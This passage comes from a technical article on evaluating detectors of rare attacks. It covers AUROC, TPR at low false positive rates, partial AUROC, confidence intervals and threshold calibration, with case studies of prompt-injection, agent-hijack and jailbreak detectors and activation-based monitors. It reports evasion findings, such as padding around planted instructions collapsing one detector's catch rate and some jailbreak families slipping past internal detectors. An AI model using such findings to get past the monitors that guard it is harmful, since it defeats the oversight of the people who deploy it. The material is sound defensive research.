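It can also be difficult to guess which inputs are hard for a detector. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the detector ProtectAI v2 raised false alarms on 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but on 30.1% of AgentDojo's benign tool outputs. Another detector, PIGuard, gave a suspicion score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change. Few people would have picked that message as a hard negative, so an evaluator needs benign examples from the system the detector will protect.

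### New tools and a second benchmark

An FPR measured before deployment can also become outdated when the agents change. To simulate the arrival of new tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names from the trained detectors. With every name hidden, the recurrent network's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and its FPR rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. At that FPR and a 2% attack rate, even a detector that caught every hijack would have a precision of only 2.7%.

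The behavioural regression does not use tool names, so its AUROC stayed at 0.830. The recurrent network went from best to worst of the three detectors that do not read the session's text. The ranking began to change when about half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar names.

The recurrent network failed because it represented every unfamiliar tool with the same symbol, which never appeared in its training data. When Abbasi and colleagues randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names with this symbol during training, the FPR stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% no matter how many names they hid. The AUROC still fell, but only to 0.794.

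The detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on 2,294 hijacked and 392 benign sessions from AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The combined regression raised an alarm on 22.5% of the hijacked sessions and 22.4% of the benign ones. When the two rates are equal, precision equals the attack rate, so an alarm provides no information about whether a session was hijacked.

The AgentDojo sessions did contain usable signals. When Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors of the same types on some AgentDojo tasks and tested them on others, the detectors reached AUROCs between 0.741 and 0.996. But the best of them, the text classifier, could again rely on surface wording, because five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the benign ones.

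The simpler detectors also relied on superficial cues, especially the length of the text that tools returned, which an attacker can change. In AgentDrift, adding 1,200 characters to the text around each planted instruction cut the combined regression's TPR from 0.771 to 0.033.

AlignmentCheck, which needs no training on either benchmark, had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. But at a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.096 with Llama and 0.320 with Claude. On AgentDrift, its precision with Claude was only 0.054, because its FPR was 31.3%, compared with 3.8% on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo results may themselves be optimistic, since Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck on that benchmark.

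Abbasi and colleagues studied transfer in only one direction between one pair of benchmarks. The benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks, session origins and definitions of a hijack, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the failure.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* found a similar problem among fifteen detectors of planted text. It ranked them on AgentDojo and on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. The rank correlation was 0.01, so a detector's rank on one benchmark barely predicted its rank on the other. PIGuard, whose training data included more than a thousand BIPIA inputs, did best on BIPIA but very badly on AgentDojo. False positive rates transferred better, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between AgentDojo and a second agent benchmark, τ-bench.

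### What to report beside AUROC

Supporters of AUROC can fairly object that it is not meant to measure precision. McDermott and colleagues reject the complaint that AUROC is "optimistic" when positives are rare, because its meaning as a probability does not depend on the class ratio. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) similarly explains that AUPRC is usually lower than AUROC on imbalanced data because the two areas "look at different things". It adds that no AUROC value is high enough to show that a model is useful, since AUROC ignores the harm that each kind of error does.

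This is a good defence of the measure. The combined regression ranks the hijacked session first in about 88% of pairs, and its many false alarms do not contradict that. But the defence does not justify reporting AUROC alone. Richardson and colleagues describe calculating precision from a point on the ROC curve, and the area under the curve does not determine that point.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends that a report meant to inform deployment also include a measure of calibration and the counts of correct and wrong decisions at the operating point. For a detector of rare attacks, the essential additions are the TPR and FPR at a threshold chosen without the test data. The report also has to describe the kinds of benign input and give the FPR for each.

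Abbasi and colleagues recommend stating precision and calibrated average precision at several attack rates, with confidence intervals. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* also advises using a range of attack rates. For the example detector at an FPR of 1%, such a report on a million inputs would look like this:

| Attack rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,720 | 9,900 | 27% |
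| 0.1% | 372 | 9,990 | 3.6% |
| 0.01% | 37 | 9,999 | 0.4% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row, so an operator who does not know the attack rate can still predict most of the workload from benign traffic alone. But the number of alarms for each attack caught rises from about 28 at an attack rate of 0.1% to about 270 at 0.01%.

Whether 28 alarms per attack is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If an analyst can check each one in a minute, finding an attack takes about half an hour. If the system blocks the input instead, it rejects nearly 10,000 harmless requests to stop 372 attacks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* similarly says that more false alarms may be acceptable when an alarm leads to phoning a customer back before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. It also suggests running the check only before high-value decisions.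 If attacks make up a larger share of the inputs there, precision rises without any change to the detector.

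## Performance at very low false positive rates

When one input in a thousand carries an attack, a detector that catches 80% of attacks needs an FPR of about 0.08% for half of its alarms to be real. AUROC is the equally weighted average of TPR over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the narrow range of rates that an operator can tolerate has almost no influence on it.

### How much of the area lies below 1%

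The ROC plot is one unit wide and one unit high, so false positive rates between 0 and 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. The example detector has an AUROC of 0.921, of which about 0.003 comes from this range. False positive rates above 50% contribute 0.497, or 54% of the total, although no operator would choose a threshold that raises an alarm on most benign inputs.

The bound that showed the threshold on the Thunderbird logs to be too strict follows from the same geometry. Let α be the highest FPR the operator accepts, and TPR(α) the share of attacks the detector catches at that rate. A ROC curve never falls as the FPR increases. To the left of α, its height is therefore at most TPR(α), which gives an area of at most α × TPR(α). To the right of α, its height is at most 1, which gives at most 1 − α. Adding the two parts,

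AUROC ≤ α × TPR(α) + (1 − α) = 1 − α × (1 − TPR(α))

If the TPR is 0 at a false positive rate α of 1%, the AUROC can still be as high as 0.99. A detector reaches this limit by scoring 1% of benign inputs above every attack and the other 99% below. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of benign inputs would catch no attacks with it.

Solving the inequality for the TPR shows what a given AUROC guarantees:

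TPR(α) ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / α

| Highest acceptable FPR | Highest AUROC of a detector that catches nothing | AUROC that guarantees a TPR of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.99995 |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.921 can have a TPR of 0 at any FPR below 7.9%. At an FPR of 1%, its TPR could be anywhere from 0 to 93%.

### Three detectors with the same AUROC

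Detectors with ordinary bell-shaped scores can also differ widely at low false positive rates. Suppose benign scores still follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but attacked scores follow one of these:

- narrow: mean 1.58, standard deviation 0.5
- original: mean 2, standard deviation 1
- wide: mean 3.16, standard deviation 2.

By the earlier formula for normal scores, all three detectors have an AUROC of 0.921. Their true positive rates are very different:

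| FPR | Threshold | TPR, narrow | TPR, original | TPR, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.1% | 13.8% | 51.4% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 6.8% | 37.2% | 66.2% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 44.8% | 63.9% | 77.6% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 72.5% | 76.4% | 82.6% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 93.0% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| 50% | 0 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 94.3% |

An FPR of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33. The narrow detector gives most attacks a score near 1.58, which is higher than most benign scores but below the threshold. The wide detector gives many attacks scores far above the threshold, but it also gives a few attacks lower scores than most benign inputs. In a million inputs that include a thousand attacks, each of the three detectors raises 9,990 false alarms at this threshold. The narrow detector catches 68 attacks, the wide detector catches 662, and the third catches 372.

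At thresholds above 3.16, where the FPR is below 0.08%, the narrow detector is worse than guessing because it flags a larger share of benign inputs than of attacks.

The areas are equal because the curves cross. The narrow detector's curve is the lowest of the three at small false positive rates, rises above the original detector's at about 12% and the wide detector's at about 15%, and is the highest from there on. The area it gains at these higher rates offsets what it loses at the lower ones. If the curves did not cross, the detector with the higher curve would catch at least as many attacks at every FPR, and AUROC would rank the detectors correctly for any operator.

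Hand (2009) says in *Measuring classifier performance* that ROC curves often cross in practice. Developers often improve a model in small steps, so they compare versions with similar curves, and one of two similar curves is seldom higher everywhere. Hand cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that was best at every threshold.

### The argument from membership inference

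Privacy researchers met the same problem in membership inference, where an attacker tries to learn whether a model's training data included a particular record, such as a patient's. The attacker scores each record, and the positives are the records that were in the training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that average measures of success are wrong for this task, and illustrated this with two hypothetical attacks.

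Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, so it is right 50.05% of the time overall (0.1% plus half of 99.9%). Attack B has the same 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Attack B is practically useless, but attack A completely breaches the privacy of the 0.1% it identifies.

AUROC also fails to show how dangerous attack A is. If 0.1% of members outscore every non-member and the rest score at random, the AUROC is 0.001 + 0.999/2, or 0.5005. Carlini and colleagues give a value of about 0.51. A reader would normally dismiss an attack with either value.

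The attack in their real example fails in the opposite way. It labels the examples with the smallest errors as members, because a model usually makes smaller errors on examples it trained on. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the smallest errors, where members should have been most common, only 48% were members. At false positive rates below 20%, the attack's TPR was never better than chance, and at 0.1% it was zero. The attack was good only at recognising non-members, since the 1% of pictures with the largest errors were all non-members.

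Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. They prefer these rates to precision and recall because the share of members among the records is often unknown. Researchers in the field still follow this advice. For example, *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) treats the TPR at very low FPRs as a stringent test of its attack. In work on detecting machine-written text, *WaveDetect* (2026) also adds the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% to its evaluation because AUROC may hide weaknesses in that region.

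Only part of the argument applies to detecting adversarial perturbations. Like a privacy attacker, the operator of a detector has no use for thresholds with a high FPR. But the detector also needs a reasonably high TPR. A privacy attacker can succeed by exposing a few people, while a detector that catches one attack in a thousand protects almost nobody, however reliable its alarms are.

### Hand's objection and the reply

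Hand's main objection to AUROC concerns the harm caused by errors. An evaluator who knows how harmful a missed attack is relative to a false alarm can choose the threshold that minimises total harm. An evaluator who does not know this ratio can average the minimum harm over a range of plausible ratios. Hand asked which of these averages corresponds to AUROC.

The answer is an average that depends on the detector. Draw thresholds at random from the detector's own scores, attacked and benign together. For each threshold, take the ratio of harms for which it is the best choice, and calculate the loss at that ratio. If the two harms always add up to 1, the average loss is

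2π(1 − π) × (1 − AUROC)

where π is the attack rate. A higher AUROC therefore means a lower average loss, but a detector with a different distribution of scores gives different weights to the possible ratios.

For a detector with normally distributed scores on a balanced test set, AUROC gives 17% of the weight to cases where the two errors are about equally harmful (within a factor of two) if attacked scores are centred on 2, as in the original example. If they are centred on 1, the share rises to 46%. Hand gives a more extreme example with two ROC curves that both have an area of 0.75. AUROC puts about 70% of the weight on exactly equal harms for one curve and none for the other.

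Hand calls this incoherent, because the harm of an error depends on the problem, not on the classifier that made it. He compares it to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then calling the one with the larger number taller. His proposed replacement, the H measure, averages the minimum loss over the same distribution of ratios for every classifier. On data about bank customers, one model had the higher AUROC (0.591 against 0.567), but the other had the higher H (0.038 against 0.035). Unlike AUROC, however, the H measure changes with the attack rate, which makes it less convenient when that rate is unknown.

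Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the incoherence comes from assuming that operators always use the best threshold. They consider this too optimistic, because an operator may not know how to find the best threshold, and the best one on validation data may not be the best on new data. In their alternative, the operator picks an input at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the harms are. All ratios of harms are equally likely. If the two classes also have equal weight, the average loss is

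1/4 + (1 − AUROC) / 2

This procedure is the same for every detector, which makes AUROC a consistent measure of average loss. Even a perfect ranking has an average loss of 1/4, because a randomly chosen threshold is usually a bad one.

In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) responded that this use of AUROC is coherent but inappropriate. It could suit a screening programme that can investigate only a fixed share of cases and does not yet know what share. But it assumes that the programme is as likely to investigate almost everyone as almost no one. In *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) add the example of Stoneman syndrome, which affects about one person in two million, so nobody screening for it would want to flag 90% of the population.

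Rare attacks make the assumption look worse still. Flach and colleagues also give a formula that keeps the true class sizes:

average loss = 2π(1 − π) × (1 − AUROC) + [π² + (1 − π)²] / 2

At an attack rate of 0.1%, this is 0.499 for a perfect detector and 0.501 for the worst possible one. Almost every randomly chosen input is benign, so the thresholds flag half of the traffic on average, and the detector's quality hardly affects the value.

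Both sides accept AUROC as a measure of ranking. The reply answers the charge of incoherence, but it gives an operator no reason to care about thresholds that flag half of the traffic. Hand and Anagnostopoulos reach the same conclusion on that point as Carlini and colleagues, with a different argument.

### Jailbreak detectors that read a model's internals

How much this matters for real detectors is the subject of *Beyond AUROC*, the study of jailbreak detectors mentioned in the first section. The researchers tested four detectors that use signals from inside a language model:

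- MTK follows a prompt through the model's layers and compares its internal representation with those of 1,600 stored reference prompts, half of them benign and half malicious.
- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would change in training, with those of safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect looks for internal signals linked to the model's tendency to refuse.
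- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations of the MTK reference prompts.

As a baseline, they added windowed perplexity, which measures how unlikely a stretch of text is under a language model. They ran all five on four open chat models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna), against twelve families of published jailbreaks, each with 19 to 500 prompts.

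The researchers first checked whether thresholds set for a 5% FPR produced that rate on other prompts. They set each threshold at the score that 5% of a sample of benign prompts exceeded. When the sample was 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, MTK raised false alarms on 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the language model. With a sample of 200, chance alone would rarely raise the rate above about 9%. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model had an FPR above 5%.

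Dolly prompts got lower scores than real users' prompts, so the thresholds set on them were too low. Their scores from MTK and the linear probe were low partly because both methods also used other Dolly prompts as benign reference data. The small sample was not the main cause, since thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK a lower FPR on real prompts than the Dolly thresholds did.

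Thresholds that are too low also make a detector look better at catching attacks. With the Dolly threshold, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2, averaged over the twelve families. With a threshold based on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, its FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was 5.4%, close to the intended 5%, but it caught only 57.0% of attacks on average.

Results for some families are much worse than the average. The next table shows MTK's results with the ToxicChat thresholds for the SAA family and for all twelve families.

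| Language model | AUROC, SAA | TPR at a 5% budget, SAA | Mean AUROC, all families | Mean TPR at a 5% budget, all families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.942 | 0.114 | 0.935 | 0.570 |
| Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.002 | 0.962 | 0.742 |
| Mistral | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.608 |
| Vicuna | 0.850 | 0.026 | 0.912 | 0.554 |

On Llama-3, MTK scored an SAA prompt above a benign one in about 92% of pairs, but it caught only 1 of 500 SAA prompts at a false positive rate of 3.2%. A detector with the same AUROC would have caught about 55% at that rate if its scores for SAA and benign prompts were normally distributed with equal standard deviations.

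The results on Llama-2 show how this happens. An AUROC of 0.942 means that, on average, 5.8% of benign prompts outscore an SAA prompt. The SAA scores are so close together that nearly all of them rank at about this point. MTK caught 11.4% of the SAA prompts at an actual FPR of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. This is an extreme version of the narrow detector. A slightly different sample of benign prompts could have moved the threshold enough to change the result on Llama-2, but the failure on Llama-3 was stable.

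All the SAA prompts in the original collection contain the same harmful request, so the result might have been specific to that request. The researchers built a version with 850 different requests, and MTK still detected only 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna.

The problem extended beyond MTK and SAA. Of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a language model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20% at the 5% budget. Nine still did when SAA was excluded.

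Some true positive rates are low because the detector barely separates attacks from benign inputs. The linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.586 for SAA on Llama-3, so no threshold would have made it useful against that attack family. MTK also failed on Llama-3, but a somewhat lower threshold would catch many of the attacks while raising more false alarms. AUROC is still worth reporting alongside the TPR because it distinguishes these two kinds of failure.

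At a budget of 1%, the ranking of the detectors changed. These are the averages over the twelve families on Llama-3:

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR at a 5% budget | Mean TPR at a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 0.742 | 0.174 |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 0.646 | 0.200 |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 0.683 | 0.416 |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 0.233 | 0.160 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 0.085 | 0.012 |

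MTK had the highest mean AUROC in the study, 0.962, but the linear probe had the highest TPR of any internal detector at a 1% false positive rate, 0.416. Selecting a detector by AUROC would therefore have meant choosing MTK, which caught fewer than half as many attacks as the probe at that rate. Windowed perplexity almost matched MTK at 1%, although on average it ranks prompts only slightly better than chance. It caught every SAA prompt on three of the four language models, whereas no internal detector caught more than 10% of them on any model. The researchers suggest using it alongside the internal detectors, since it does poorly against attacks written in fluent language.

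The choice of reference prompts also affected the results at low false positive rates far more than it affected AUROC. When the researchers redrew MTK's reference prompts at random and kept everything else fixed, the share of SAA prompts it detected on Mistral ranged from 0 to 100%. They then replaced 200 of the malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama-3, this raised the TPR for SAA from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered the average for the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced the TPR for SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Swapping in ordinary malicious prompts instead had much smaller effects.

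Several features of the study limit how far these numbers apply elsewhere. The researchers adapted GradSafe for three of the language models and HiddenDetect for all four, so the tables do not compare the detectors fairly. With 500 benign test prompts, an FPR of 1% corresponds to only five false alarms. The attackers were not trying to evade the detectors. These limitations do not weaken the central finding that a high AUROC does not imply a high TPR at a low FPR, because a single family with a high AUROC and a TPR near zero is enough to show it.

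The pattern also appears in a milder form for language-model agents. A monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) combines the model's internal activations with observable information. On one test set, it had an AUROC of 0.957 but a TPR of 64.2% at a threshold certified to keep the FPR within 5%. On another, its AUROC was lower (0.935) but its TPR was higher (71.9%). Both results were better than those of monitors without the activations, but neither reached the 80% that the evaluation required.

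### TPR at a fixed false positive rate

The simplest remedy is to choose an FPR and report the TPR at that FPR. This TPR is easy to interpret and directly comparable between detectors. At an FPR of 1%, it is enough to distinguish the narrow, original and wide detectors.

The true positive rate at a single false positive rate describes only one point on the ROC curve. MTK beats the linear probe on Llama-3 at a 5% false positive rate but loses to it at 1%, so an evaluation at one rate can favour the wrong detector for an operator who needs a different rate. Reporting results at several rates, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, reduces this risk.

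An average across attack families can also hide a near-complete failure. MTK's mean TPR of 74.2% on Llama-3 includes the attack family of which it caught only 0.2%. *Beyond AUROC* therefore recommends reporting the TPR for each family, along with the threshold's actual FPR on traffic like that seen in deployment.

A TPR "at 1% FPR" can be measured in two ways. An evaluator can read it off the ROC curve of the test data, which assumes a threshold that gives exactly 1% FPR on those data, or set the threshold on other benign inputs and measure both rates on the test data. The second method is closer to what an operator will experience, and the Dolly thresholds show that the difference can be large.

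### ROC curves with a logarithmic axis

On an ordinary ROC plot, false positive rates below 1% occupy a hundredth of the width, so curves that differ greatly there look the same. A logarithmic false positive axis gives every factor of ten the same width, so if it runs from 0.01% to 100%, the region below 1% takes up half the plot. The reader can then see the true positive rate at low false positive rates and where two curves cross.

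Carlini and colleagues use logarithmic scales on both axes, which suits membership inference because a TPR of 0.1% can already be a serious breach. For an attack detector, the difference between catching half of the attacks and catching all of them is important, but it fills less than a tenth of the height of a logarithmic axis from 0.01% to 100%. A logarithmic scale for the FPR and a linear one for the TPR show this difference more clearly.

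A logarithmic axis also cannot show an FPR of zero. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026), which includes a membership inference test, omits points with an FPR of zero from its plot. If a detector catches many attacks before its first false alarm, the omitted points are the best part of its curve. The left end of the plot is also the least reliable, because it depends on a handful of benign inputs. In a test with 1,000 benign inputs, the lowest FPR above zero that the plot can show is 0.1%. The area under a curve on a logarithmic axis is not the AUROC, so it is not a sound basis for judging detectors.

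### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC is a single number, like AUROC, but it measures the area under the ROC curve only over a limited range of false positive rates. McClish proposed it in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve* (1989) for comparing medical tests when only some false positive rates are of interest, and applied it to CT scans of the head.

The raw area is awkward to read because its maximum depends on the width of the range. As the documentation of the statistics program MedCalc points out, a perfect test scores only 0.2 over the range from 0 to 20%. McClish therefore rescaled the area so that guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For a range from 0 to α with an area of A,

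rescaled partial AUROC = ½ × [1 + (A − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)]

Here α²/2 is the area under the diagonal in that range, and α is the area of a perfect detector. For the three detectors with the same AUROC, a range from 0 to 1% gives the following results:

| Measure | Narrow | Original | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Partial AUROC | 0.0003 | 0.0026 | 0.0060 |
| Partial AUROC divided by α | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
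| Rescaled partial AUROC | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Dividing the partial area by α gives the average TPR over the range, which is the probability that a random attack outscores a random benign input from the highest-scoring 1%. McClish's version uses the familiar scale of AUROC, but that can also mislead, since the original detector has an AUROC of 0.92 and a McClish value of 0.63 with no change in its behaviour.

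Richardson and colleagues compared good and poor early retrieval using the rescaled area under the ROC curve up to an FPR of 10%. Saito and Rehmsmeier's two classifiers both have an AUROC of 0.8, but this area is 0.71 for the one with good early retrieval and 0.57 for the other.

An FPR limit of 10% is far too high for rare attacks. If 0.1% of inputs are attacks, a detector with an FPR of 10% has a precision of at most 1%, even if it catches every attack. The partial area up to 10% also has the full area's weakness on a smaller scale, because FPRs below 1% contribute at most a tenth of it. A detector that catches no attacks up to an FPR of 1% and all of them beyond it still has a rescaled partial AUROC of 0.95.

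Which detector scores higher can also depend on the limit. In Davis and Goadrich's example, curve I reaches a true positive rate of 50% before any false alarm, while curve II rises slowly at first but reaches 100% by an FPR of 25%. Curve I has the larger partial area for any limit below about 32%, and curve II has the larger area above that. Evaluators should therefore fix the limit before seeing the results, and base it on the number of false alarms the operator can handle.

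### The attack rate and the choice of budget

The TPR at a fixed FPR, the ROC curve on a logarithmic axis and partial AUROC use only the true and false positive rates, so, like AUROC, they do not depend on the attack rate. Richardson and colleagues confirmed this for partial AUROC in simulations with different class ratios.

The attack rate still matters when an operator chooses a false positive rate to examine. For the wide detector, lowering the FPR from 1% to 0.1% reduces the TPR only from 66% to 51%. If 1% of inputs carry an attack, precision rises from 40% to 84%. If 0.1% do, precision rises from 6% to 34%, and the operator may need to consider even lower FPRs.

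## Measuring with few attacks and setting a threshold

Reported AUROC, TPR and FPR values are estimates from a limited test set. As the simulations with random scores showed, a low attack rate does not bias the AUROC, but a test set with few attacks can give a result far from the true value. Confirming a very low false positive rate, by contrast, requires many benign inputs.

### The sampling error of AUROC

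Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of AUROC, which is the typical distance between the measured value and the true one. With A for the true AUROC, n₁ for the number of attacked inputs and n₀ for the number of benign inputs,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

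Q₁ is the chance that two random attacks both outscore the same random benign input. Q₂ is the chance that one random attack outscores two random benign inputs.

A(1 − A) is the variance of a single pair, which is either in the right order or not. If all the pairs were independent, the other two terms would be zero. But ten attacks and 10,000 benign inputs form 100,000 pairs, and each attack belongs to 10,000 of them, so one attack with a low score puts thousands of pairs in the wrong order. The Q₂ term accounts for pairs that share an attack, and the Q₁ term for pairs that share a benign input. After the division, the Q₂ term is inversely proportional to the number of attacks, and the Q₁ term to the number of benign inputs.

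Q₁ and Q₂ depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil offer a shortcut that needs only the AUROC: Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). For an AUROC of 0.921, Q₁ − A² is 0.0053 and Q₂ − A² is 0.0349. With ten attacks and 10,000 benign inputs,

SE² = (0.073 + 9 × 0.0053 + 9,999 × 0.0349) / 100,000 = 0.0035

so the standard error is 0.059. If the 100,000 pairs were independent, it would be about 0.0009. The next table gives the standard error for other test sets.

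| Attacks | 100 benign inputs | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

With ten attacks, going from a hundred benign inputs to a million hardly makes the AUROC estimate more precise. An evaluator with a million benign inputs knows almost exactly what share of them each attack outscores, but AUROC is the average of those shares, and ten shares are too few for a precise average. *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic* describes a "placement" method based on such shares, and its simple structure makes the sources of the error easy to see.

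Hanley and McNeil found that the shortcut gives slightly larger standard errors than a calculation based on bell-shaped scores when the AUROC is above 0.8. For the two bell curves in the worked example, Q₁ and Q₂ are both 0.866, which gives a standard error of 0.041 with ten attacks and 0.0043 with 1,000, again with 10,000 benign inputs. The shortcut overstates the standard error by about 9% when the classes are equally large, but by 44% with ten attacks and 10,000 benign inputs.

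A 95% confidence interval is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The shortcut gives an interval of 0.909 to 0.933 with 1,000 attacks and 0.805 to 1.037 with ten, although no AUROC can exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil explain that estimates close to 1 are skewed towards 0.5. They advise an asymmetric interval when a test is equivalent to so few independent pairs that fewer than about five would be in the wrong order. The test with ten attacks is equivalent to about 21 independent pairs, of which fewer than two would be in the wrong order. Calculating the interval for the log-odds of the AUROC and converting back gives an asymmetric interval of 0.70 to 0.98.

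*Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) separated the effect of the number of positives from the effect of their share. Its simulations used medical records with 149 predictors, in which 0.92% of cases involved a suicide attempt, and varied the size of the training and evaluation data. The bias and variability of AUROC and the reliability of its confidence intervals depended on the number of suicide attempts, not their share. With 1,000 attempts, the bias was close to zero. Some of the bias with fewer attempts may have come from poorly trained models, since the amount of training data also varied.

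At an attack rate of 0.1%, a random sample needs about a million inputs to include 1,000 attacks, which is a good reason to enrich test sets with attacks.

### Comparing detectors and resampling related inputs

Comparing two detectors takes more data than measuring one. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an evaluator using separate samples for two tests needs 176 positives and 176 negatives for each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.900. But evaluators usually run both detectors on the same inputs, so an unusually hard set of attacks lowers both AUROCs and affects their difference less.

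In *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988) estimate the variance of each detector's AUROC and the covariance between the AUROCs directly from the data, without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. If two detectors' AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.019 and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference is 0.012. Treating the AUROCs as independent would give 0.027.

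For one detector, the method calculates the standard error from the spread of the shares described above. In the earlier set of eight inputs, the three attacks outscore 100%, 80% and 70% of the benign inputs, counting the tie as half. Combining the variance of these shares with the variance of the corresponding shares for the five benign inputs gives a standard error of 0.16 for the AUROC of 0.833.

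The bootstrap is an alternative that also works for precision, F1 or the TPR at a threshold. The evaluator draws inputs at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, and recalculates the measure. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the test set has only three attacks, about 5% of resamples contain none, and AUROC is then undefined. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on a security product for language models, avoids this by resampling separately within each combination of data source and class. It uses 10,000 resamples. More resamples make the ends of the interval more stable, but the report explains that the interval's width depends on the size of the test set.

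Neither method can compensate for kinds of attack missing from the test set. If ten attacks all outscore every benign input, every resample has an AUROC of 1 and the interval has zero width, even though an eleventh attack might score very low.

Both methods in their basic form also assume independent inputs. Suppose 1,000 attacks are light rewordings of ten originals, and all rewordings of an original get nearly the same score. The test then provides little more information than the ten originals would, and the standard error is close to 0.059 rather than 0.006. *Within-Cluster Resampling Methods for Clustered Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Data* (Miao, 2014) describes the same problem in medical studies where each patient contributes several results. Standard methods can misjudge the variance of AUROC on such data and lead to wrong conclusions.

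The remedy is to resample whole groups of related inputs. *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* (2026), which used 2,612 scans from 2,223 patients, resampled patients and included every scan from each patient drawn. For an attack detector, a group might be all the inputs that share an original attack, a harmful request or a user task. For example, many of the 2,294 hijacked AgentDojo sessions that Abbasi and colleagues used are related, and a single agent model produced 81.3% of the sessions. When they split the sessions for training and testing, they kept all sessions with the same user task together.

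### How many benign inputs a threshold needs

To limit the FPR to 5%, an operator might collect some benign inputs, called a calibration set, and pick the threshold that 5% of them exceed. Tong, Feng and Li tested this rule in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), using the same two bell curves as in the worked example. They generated 1,000 data sets, each with about 500 benign and 500 positive inputs, and set a threshold on each. About half of the thresholds had a true FPR above 5%. Cross-validation, in which they averaged the FPR over five parts of the benign data, did no better. A threshold that just meets the limit on one sample is about as likely to be too low as too high.

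Operators who want more certainty have to set the threshold higher. The most cautious choice that the data support is the highest score in the calibration set, with an alarm only for inputs that score above it. Let α be the largest acceptable FPR, m the number of benign inputs in the calibration set, and t the score that exactly a share α of all benign traffic exceeds. The threshold is too low only if it is below t, which requires every one of the m scores to be below t. Each score is below t with probability 1 − α, so if the inputs are independent, all of them are with probability (1 − α)^m. To keep this risk at or below δ, the operator needs

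(1 − α)^m ≤ δ, or m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a limit of 5% and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the result is 58.4, so the operator needs 59 benign inputs.

| Largest acceptable FPR | Benign inputs needed for 95% confidence |
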